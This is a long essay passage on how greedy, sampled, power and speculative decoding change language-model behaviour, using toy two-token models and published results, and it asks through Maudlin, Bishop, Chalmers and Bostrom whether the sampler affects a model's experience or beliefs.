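Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2 tended to produce loops when decoded with methods that look for the most probable text. In one example, beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full list of tokens avoided the loops, but the text drifted into nonsense. They also found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time the text repeats it, so a loop strengthens itself.

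A greedy system with a finite table must eventually loop unless it stops, because it will return to an earlier state and repeat what it did from there. But with $10^{9628}$ states, the first return could come long after any real text ends, so the loops that users see must have another cause.

Loops became less common as models improved, then returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several such models AIME problems and collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one with 32 billion in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its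 greedy responses, while the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate looped in 4 percent. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops.

To find the cause, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to write walks through a simple maze. Each walk goes from a starting point to a junction with five branches and must reach the end of one particular branch. At each step in the training walks, the walker moved toward the goal 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time. Returning to the start is easy to learn, but finding the right branch is hard. A network that can't find it will split the 70 percent equally among the five branches, giving each 14 percent.

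At the junction, the most probable single action is then to go back to the start, at 30 percent. A greedy system goes back every time and never leaves the loop, even though its network gives the forward actions a total probability of 70 percent. A system that samples at temperature 1 moves forward 70 percent of the time. In a version of the task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the greedy system almost never reached the goal, while sampling at temperature 1 reached it about 72 percent of the time.

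This is strong evidence that one network can form two systems with different abilities. But the sampler only works around the network's mistake. Sampled walks in that version averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a network that had learned the probabilities perfectly.

Better training can also remove the difference. In another version of the maze, the network only had to try the branches one after another, but it slightly favored the same few each time. Greedy decoding succeeded 44 percent of the time and sampling about 99 percent. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favor unvisited branches, greedy decoding succeeded every time and sampling almost every time. So how much the greedy and sampled systems differ depends on the weights as well as the sampler.

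### How much can a better sampler improve the answers?

A more elaborate sampler can get better answers from the same weights than ordinary sampling does. Karan and Du (2025) propose power sampling in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A low temperature raises the probability of each token to a power, while power sampling does this to the probability of the whole text, so it also favors tokens that lead to high-probability continuations.

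The two-token model shows the difference. Here are the probabilities of the next two tokens after *a*:

| New text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a a* | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| *a b* | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| *b a* | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| *b b* | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Power sampling starts with *b* 33 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent at temperature 0.5, because the network is more certain of what comes after *b*. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), later work proved that the next-token probabilities in power sampling are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a factor for the quality of the future text. In this example, the factor is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ for *a* and $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ for *b*. (The sampler then rescales the results to add up to 1.)

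No computer can list every possible long text, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program drafts a block of text, picks a random position, and uses the network to rewrite everything from there. It then chooses between the old and new versions at random, favoring the more probable text. It repeats this process ten times before adding the next block. For typical answers, this generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

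On MATH500, 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at a low temperature and 74.8 percent with power sampling. A version with additional reinforcement learning solved 78.5 percent. Power sampling alone therefore closed most of the gap between the original and the retrained model, though lowering the temperature achieved more than three quarters of the same gain.

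Power sampling changes the entries in the machine table and adds states for drafts to those for finished text, because the next step depends on the current draft, including parts the program may later discard. The sampler is also harder to treat as a short script that runs after the network has finished, because the program repeatedly calls the network and uses its probabilities to choose between whole drafts.

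Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on other models and compared it with greedy decoding as well as sampling at temperature 0.6. These are the percentages of problems that two of the models solved:

| Problems and model | Greedy | Sampled | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
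| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Power sampling helped a little on the easier set but had no consistent benefit on the AIME. Repetitive endings on the AIME were also about twice as common with power sampling as with ordinary sampling. The differences between greedy and ordinary sampling are small throughout. The largest, 16.7 against 10.0 percent, is two problems out of 30, and the greedy figure comes from a single run.

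Even when their average scores are similar, a sampled system can solve problems over several attempts that a greedy one never solves. The smaller Qwen model solved 408 of the 500 MATH problems at least once in eight sampled attempts. Its greedy run solved 359, and repeating that run would have added little because, apart from the effects of numerical rounding, it would have given the same answers.

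One early token can also affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues raised the smaller model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 13.2 percent by forcing it to begin its response with "Alright", as a version trained with reinforcement learning usually did. They did not change the weights or the temperature.

### When does the choice make little difference?

In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems. Mixtral-8x7B answered 30.4 percent correctly with greedy decoding and 30.3 percent at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.7 and 12.1 percent. Only OLMoE-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got clearly worse, falling from 5.8 to 3.8 percent. Grover told the models to give only the final number, so the sampler often had few tokens to change. Similar averages also don't prove that a model got the same problems right with both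 decoding methods.

Results on harder problems are mixed. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made almost no difference to how two Gemma 4 models performed on mechanical engineering tasks. Ministral-3's success rate fell from 54 to 42 percent over the same range, while a model that reasoned before answering did better at higher temperatures.

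A sampler also has little effect when the network gives one token nearly all the probability. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, looked for nearly deterministic decisions in six models at temperature 1. They told a model how many heads had come up in 10 coin tosses and asked it to predict the number in 100 tosses. Then they simulated 10 tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model the new result, and repeated the process.

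Suppose a model always answers with the observed proportion, such as 70 after seeing 7 heads in 10. The results then drift by chance until they reach 0 or 10 heads and stay there. A run that starts with 7 heads ends with all heads 70 percent of the time, so the start has a permanent effect. If a model instead draws its predictions from stable expectations about coins, the effect of the start should disappear. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start almost exactly as they would if it repeated the observed proportion. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared for all six models in another task, predicting a man's lifespan from his current age.

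The test is better at detecting determinism than at detecting chance. Suppose a model always adds one extra head and one extra tail to the tosses it has seen, so that after 10 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 92 heads in 100. Its answers involve no chance, but the simulated tosses can move the process away from either end, and the effect of the start disappears, so Cui and Yu would probably classify the model as random.

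The result for GPT-4o mini is more secure, and it suggests that the gap between greedy and sampled decoding can vary within one machine table. The two decoders may have very different probabilities in some rows but nearly the same ones in the rows for coin questions, so a user who asked only about coins would hardly notice which decoder was running.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from experiments on decoding: variability is the heart of artificial cognition. They argue that a single greedy run hides how often a model fails when the instructions change slightly, hides abilities that emerge as models grow, removes alternative lines of reasoning, and misses rare but dangerous replies. For example, if a harmful reply has one chance in 1,000, greedy decoding may never produce it, but 1,000 sampled replies will include at least one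 about 63 percent of the time.

These are good reasons to sample many times when testing a model, but weaker reasons to think that a greedy system lacks cognition, because its network still computes probabilities for all the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues also argue against Thinking Machines Lab's repeatable arithmetic. But that arithmetic works with sampled decoding too, and using a different seed for each run would preserve the variety they value.

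Joshi and colleagues offer a useful standard for comparing systems, which they call semantic stability. Two runs match if they have the same meaning or task result, even if the words differ. A functionalist who adopted this standard could count a model as one system under both decoders if its answers differed only in wording. A model that loops at temperature 0 and finds the answer at temperature 1 would still count as two systems.

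### Has the model thought of a number?

An online discussion of ChatGPT raised a puzzle about what a decoder determines in advance. A user asks the model to think of a number between 1 and 100, keep it secret, and reply only "Ready", after which the user will ask yes-or-no questions about the number. The puzzle is whether the model has already chosen a number when it replies "Ready".

When a model in a guessing game says "Ready", it may not yet have a number in mind, even if the number it will reveal is already settled. If the model also writes the questions, ideal greedy decoding (temperature zero) settles everything after "Ready", including that number, whereas sampled decoding can lead to different numbers from the same context. In the seeded description, however, the rest of a sampled run is also settled at that point. The laws of physics could similarly settle today which number a person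 will think of tomorrow, without the person having that number in mind today.

The machine's states give a better test. A person who is thinking of 37 and a person who is thinking of 42 are in different states when they say "Ready". In the probabilistic description, an ordinary language model is in the same state in both cases, because its context is the same. If one sampled run ends with 37 and another with 42, nothing about the model's state at "Ready" made the difference. (A reasoning model could write the number in hidden text before it replied. If that text stayed in the context, the two runs would be in different states.)

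A network could also compute the same number, say 37, every time it receives this prompt, and give nearly all its probability to answers that fit 37. The number would then be fixed when the network outputs "Ready", both with greedy decoding and, for practical purposes, with sampling. So whether a number is fixed depends mainly on how consistent the network's answers to different questions are with each other.

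One could test this by copying the conversation 100 times right after "Ready" and asking each copy about a different number. If the model has chosen a number, exactly one copy should answer yes. Suppose instead that the network treats all 100 numbers as equally likely, so that it gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 in each copy. With greedy decoding, all 100 copies answer no, which rules out every number. With sampling, exactly one copy answers yes only about 37 percent of the time.

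In a single conversation, the user's questions can determine the number. Suppose the same network also takes its earlier answers into account, and the user asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. The probability of "yes" is 1/100 for the first question, 1/99 for the next, and 1/3 when three numbers remain. The greedy system therefore keeps answering no until only 99 and 100 are left, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the sampler's tie-breaking rule picks one. If the user counts down from 100 instead, the number turns out to be 1 or 2. At temperature zero, each order of questions leads to a definite number, but that number depends on the order, so it was not fixed at "Ready".

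With sampling at temperature 1, each of the 100 numbers is equally likely, whatever order the user chooses. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell this system from a person who had picked a number at random, unless they could go back to the moment after "Ready" and ask a different question. But the model could have been in only one state at that moment, whereas the person would have been in one of 100 different states.

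## Can the sampler matter when two runs produce the same text?

Greedy and sampled decoding sometimes produce the same text by chance. Starting from *a*, the greedy version of the two-token model writes ten more *a*'s, and the sampled version at temperature 1 does the same with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.006. When that happens, the network receives the same context at each step of both runs, so it does the same arithmetic and stores the same keys and values. The runs differ in that the sampler could have chosen the other token at any step of the sampled run.

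Such coincidences are more common with chatbots, which are often nearly certain of the next token. If the top token had probability 0.997 at every step, a sampled reply of 100 tokens would match the greedy reply about 74 percent of the time. (Real replies also contain less certain steps, so they would match less often than that.)

A greedy sampler normally runs different code from a random one, but a programmer could write the two so that they differ in only one line. Suppose both versions of the two-token model draw a random number, compare it with the cut of 0.6, and emit *a* if the number is lower. Otherwise they jump to another line, which emits *b* in the sampled version and *a* in the greedy version. As long as every number falls below 0.6, neither program reaches that line, and the two computers do exactly the same things although one instruction in their memories is different.

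A functionalist could argue that the two versions might still differ mentally:

1. A system's mental state depends on its machine table and on which state in the table it occupies.
2. The table includes the probability of every transition.
3. In state A, the probability of emitting *a* is 0.60 in the sampled version and 1 in the greedy version.
4. So the two versions may have different mental states even while they do the same things.

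The opposing argument is about experience, and it starts from what the computers actually do:

1. A system's experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.
2. The two versions have the same physical activity while they write the ten *a*'s.
3. So they have the same experience during that time, if they have any.

The philosophers whose work supports these arguments wrote between 1989 and 2006 about brains and computers in general, and did not discuss samplers. Applying their views to the two-token model, and later to speculative decoding, goes beyond what they claimed.

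### Can machinery that never moves affect experience?

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- Running a certain program on a certain input is enough to produce a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- A system can have an experience only if it carries out a nontrivial computation.
- A system's experience at a time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

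To show the conflict, Maudlin designs a machine that does as little as possible. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on a certain arrangement of full and empty troughs. An engineer puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them and builds an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying them exactly as Klara would.

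The arm alone computes nothing of interest, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. The engineer therefore puts a float in each trough and chains it to a block that jams the gears of a spare copy of Klara. Each copy is frozen in the state Klara would have reached at that trough. If a trough has unexpected contents, its float pulls out the block and the copy takes over from the arm. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, has Klara's full machine table because it would respond correctly to any arrangement of the troughs.

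With the original arrangement, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays frozen. If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. If experience depends only on activity, the arm alone would have the same toothache, since the frozen copies do nothing. But the arm alone carries out no real computation, so if experience requires computation, the arm has no toothache. Maudlin concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

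A defender might reply that the frozen copies change the physical activity by changing what would have happened. Maudlin answers that removing pins a pinball never comes near changes the path the ball would have taken after a different push, but not the path it actually takes. Maudlin also imagines sliding a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy without touching them. The metal would stop the copies from ever running, so Olympia would no longer have Klara's table. On a computational theory, the toothache would vanish even though the metal had no effect on what actually happened.

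The unused line in the sampler is like that piece of metal. If experience depends only on activity, replacing "emit *b*" with "emit *a*" in a line that never runs can't affect the experience. But the sampler is an easier case for a functionalist than Olympia, because the metal leaves Olympia with no real computation, whereas both versions of the language model still run the entire network. A functionalist could say that the two runs have the same experience without accepting that the arm has a toothache.

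Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar result by deleting unused parts of a program one at a time. A robot looks at a red square, and its program supposedly gives it an experience of bright red. The program also has branches for other inputs, which don't run while the robot looks at the square. An engineer deletes these branches until only a fixed sequence of states remains. After every deletion, the robot goes through the same states and gives the same report. If the experience stopped at some point, deleting an unused branch would have stopped it, which Bishop finds implausible.

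The same procedure can turn the sampled two-token model into a greedy one for a ten-token run. An engineer deletes the branch that emits *b* at the first step, then at the second, and so on. After five deletions, the model writes ten *a*'s with probability $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, and after ten it writes them with certainty. If Bishop is right, none of these deletions affects the model's experience during a run that would have produced ten *a*'s anyway.

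### Why must a machine table cover what doesn't happen?

If only the actual sequence of states matters, as in Bishop's argument, it is hard to say why a rock doesn't have the robot's experience too. Putnam showed in 1988 how to find such a sequence in almost any object. A rock's exact physical state is slightly different in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07, so we can number the states 1 to 7. If A means "state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B means "state 2, 4 or 6", the rock has gone through A B A B A B A, just like a machine that alternates between two states. Bishop accepts the comparison and concludes that functionalism must be false, because it would imply that far too many things have experiences.

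Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues instead that the rock matches only a trace of the machine, meaning the states the machine passes through in one run. The rock implements the machine only if it would go to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. Putnam's method doesn't ensure this, because slightly different surroundings could have sent the rock into some other state. If the machine also has a transition from C to D, the rock needs a state C that would lead to D, even if it never enters C.

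Even this requirement is too easy for machines without inputs to meet, because Chalmers proves that anything with a reliable clock and a dial with enough positions satisfies it. He therefore proposes describing minds as automata whose states have many parts. Each part must be in its own region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the table specifies. Very few objects have the structure that a complex table of this kind requires. Chalmers adds that a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person and still not think, because thinking requires being able to function in more than one way.

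This requirement excludes a program that types ten *a*'s whatever its input. The greedy two-token model is close to such a program because it emits *a* from both of its states, but a real network's output under greedy decoding depends on the details of its prompt.

Chalmers defines implementation for tables with fixed transitions, not probabilistic ones. His definition extends naturally to Putnam's probabilistic automata if we require that a system in state A would have a 0.60 chance of emitting *a*, with the noise drawn anew rather than held fixed. The greedy version fails this condition even when it writes the same text as the sampled version, so under this extension the two runs implement different probabilistic automata.

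Chalmers says that a transition has to occur in "all (or perhaps most) situations". If "most" meant more than half, the sampled two-token model would implement the greedy table as well as its own, because it emits *a* more than half the time from either state. Distinguishing the two systems requires a stricter threshold or a table that lists the probabilities.

However, Chalmers's reason for requiring counterfactuals doesn't clearly apply to the sampler's chances. The requirement is meant to keep rocks from implementing minds, and the network's structure already does that, because both versions would compute different probabilities from a different context and no rock would. A functionalist could therefore require the right counterfactuals inside the network and ignore the unused line in the sampler, but would have to explain why an unused part of the network can matter when an unused part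 of the sampler can't.

Bishop and Chalmers's dispute over the robot raises a similar question. Chalmers objects that the clockwork robot, unlike the original, has lost its sensitivity to input. Bishop replies that a fault could freeze the original robot's stored camera image on a red square. The robot would then always report red, yet its program would receive the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. But the program keeps all its branches and would respond differently if the stored image changed. The fault cuts the program off from the world without removing any of the transitions that Chalmers requires. Chalmers likewise argues that people whose senses have all failed still have the right organization, because their visual cortex would respond if stimulated.

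### Can a computational theory ignore the idle parts?

Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument only in a footnote, saying it needs a detailed treatment of its own. Other philosophers have tried to answer it by changing the account of what a computation is.

Olympia may not compute. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia doesn't meet this requirement, because the contents of the troughs don't drive its arm. A language model meets it with either sampler, because the tokens in its context drive the network's arithmetic at every step.

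Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues instead that a computation doesn't need the idle parts. On Klein's account, computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out, so a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others. If the random numbers count as inputs, the greedy version of the two-token model runs the sampled program correctly whenever every number falls below 0.6. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also says Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

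These replies aim to save computational theories of consciousness, but they don't support the idea that the sampler's unused line affects experience. Klein's account counts against that idea, because the line plays no part in the activity. A functionalist who adopts such an account has to give up the assumption that experience depends on every probability in the machine table.

### Do unreliable parts make less of a mind?

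In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) gives a reason to think that an inert object can matter. Suppose a computer made of copper wires runs a program that produces an experience. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, at places where no current was crossing, and then pulls the two halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program.

Bostrom argues that there are now two experiences. If a copy of a brain in severe pain added no further pain, there would seem to be nothing wrong with making one, and he finds that implausible. The second experience must have begun when the sheet went in, because moving the halves apart afterwards makes no relevant difference. But the sheet blocked no current, so its only effect was to let the two halves do different things.

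If experience depends only on activity, the sheet in Bostrom's example can't have changed the number of experiences. Someone who holds that view must say either that two separate computers can share one experience or that the original computer already had two. Both answers are awkward, so the example is evidence that unused possibilities matter. But the sheet affects only how many experiences there are, not what they are like, and changing the unused line in a sampler doesn't divide anything in two.

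Bostrom also considers computers that work by luck. An AND-gate should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate is correct only 99 percent of the time. About 4 in 100,000 runs with 1,000 such operations would have no errors. If one of these error-free runs matches a program that would produce an experience on a normal computer, does the experience occur?

Bostrom's answer depends on why the gates are unreliable. If each gate has a sound mechanism that a random switch sometimes disables, and no switch disabled a gate during the run, the program ran normally. If some switches did disable their gates and the random outputs happened to be correct, the computer only mimicked the program. The hardest case is a gate with no sound mechanism, only a 99 percent tendency to give the right output. As that tendency weakens toward pure chance, the computer goes from running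 the program to not running it, with no obvious point where this changes.

Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually, so that a system could produce 0.85 of a mind. There would be less experience, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache, but it would not feel any fainter. Alternatively, there may be no fact about whether the program ran. Bostrom thinks fractional amounts could make our concept of a mind more precise in such cases.

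Applying this idea to the ten *a*'s requires choosing a table as the standard for correct operation, and nothing makes the greedy table the correct choice. If we did choose it, the sampled version would count as a greedy machine that works only 60 percent of the time. It would then have less experience than the greedy version, and raising the temperature would reduce the amount further. But by the table for temperature 1, the sampled version works properly and the greedy version is at fault, because it never emits *b*.

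Another difference is that Bostrom's unreliable gates are spread throughout the computer, whereas the sampler draws a token after the network has finished a step. The network's arithmetic is equally reliable in both versions. With a pseudo-random generator, the draw is as reliable as any other calculation.

### Does belief depend on what would have happened?

A toothache happens at a particular time and is complete while it lasts, so it's natural to explain it by what happens in the brain at that time. Many philosophers think beliefs are more like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility depends on what the glass would do if someone dropped it. Maudlin concedes that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than experience, and that Olympia may therefore not count against a computational theory of them.

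Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a meeting is on Tuesday, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. A greedy run and a sampled run both answer "yes". But if the user asked the question in ten copies of the same conversation, the greedy system would say "yes" every time, and the sampled system would say it about six times. If belief is a disposition to speak and act in certain ways, the greedy system is a better candidate for believing that the meeting is on Tuesday, while the sampled system is more like someone who is unsure.

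If the network gave "yes" a probability of 0.997, the two systems' dispositions would be almost the same, and so would their beliefs. Someone who identifies beliefs with representations inside the network would attribute the same belief to both systems whatever that probability was.

Maudlin doubts that moving from experience to intelligence avoids the difficulty, because people use their intelligence in particular acts. Suppose Olympia's arm makes the movements needed to solve a problem. If intelligence consists in running the right program, Olympia solves the problem intelligently when the pieces of metal are out of the gears and stupidly when they are in, although the arm moves the same way both times.

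This objection is weaker for the question about the meeting. People distinguish a student who knows an answer from one who guesses it correctly, partly by what each would have written on another attempt. But the students' brain activity also differs as they write, whereas the two chatbots differ only in the sampler. If the student's knowledge lies in that brain activity, the comparison doesn't help to distinguish the chatbots.

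### What if the chances are the same but the process differs?

Speculative decoding changes a language model's activity without changing its token probabilities. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced it to make large models faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens. The large model can then compute its own probabilities at all of those positions at once, because the drafted tokens are already available. A rule decides which drafted tokens to keep.

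Let $q(x)$ be the small model's probability for the drafted token $x$ and $p(x)$ the large model's. The program accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Speculative sampling always keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model does, and sometimes rejects it otherwise. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token. To get the replacement probabilities, it computes $p - q$ for every token, where $p$ is the large model's probability and $q$ is the small model's, then sets negative values to zero and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

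Suppose that the two-token model is the large model and the last token is *a*. The small model gives *a* probability 0.80 and *b* 0.20:

| Next token | Small model's probability | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| *b* | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The totals equal the large model's probabilities, and this holds for any pair of models. If a token has probability $p$ under the large model and $q$ under the draft model, it comes out as an accepted draft with probability $\min(p, q)$ and as a replacement with probability $\max(0, p - q)$, which add up to $p$. A bad draft model wastes time but doesn't change these probabilities. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that in greedy decoding, the program accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's top choice.

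In one example of speculative decoding from Leviathan and colleagues, the large model ran only 9 times to produce a 38-token sentence. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from ordinary sampling and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. According to *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), the match is exact only within the limits of the hardware's arithmetic.

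If each step in the machine table is one token, exact speculative decoding has the same probabilistic table as ordinary sampling. A more detailed table would include the small model's draft. In that table, the next token is *a* with probability 0.75 if the small model proposed *a*, and is certain to be *b* if it proposed *b*. Averaging over the drafts, which the user never sees, gives the probability of 0.60 for *a* in the one-token table.

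According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), many programs use a shortcut that draws the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example, this would raise the probability of *a* to 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.72. The shortcut changes even the simpler table, although a user might not notice.

Chalmers gives a reason to care about the more detailed table. He compares a machine that outputs zero for every input with one that tests whether the input is prime and then outputs zero either way. He thinks most systems that implement the first don't implement the second. By that standard, speculative decoding has a different detailed organization from ordinary sampling, though both implement the same automaton at the level of tokens. Chalmers also allows that a computer running two complex AI programs at once might have two minds. If the small and large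 models each qualified, two minds would be producing one text.

On Maudlin's view, the two methods could produce different experiences because their activity differs. The small model does work that ordinary sampling doesn't need, and the large model processes drafted tokens that the program then throws away. In Chordiya's fastest setup, the program accepted 37.8 percent of the drafted tokens. If processing a token involved some experience, the large model would have experiences connected with words that never appeared in the text. But the two methods could also produce the same experience, because Maudlin's principle only rules out a difference in experience without a difference in activity.

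Bishop's argument also allows for a difference, because the machine actually goes through different states. Bostrom's case of unreliable gates gives no reason to expect less experience from speculative decoding, since a rejected draft isn't a malfunction and the large model's arithmetic remains reliable.

If beliefs are dispositions to produce certain text, exact speculative decoding leaves them unchanged, because every possible reply has the same probability as before. A company could turn it on halfway through a conversation to save time, and the chatbot would keep the same beliefs in this sense even if the change affected its experience.
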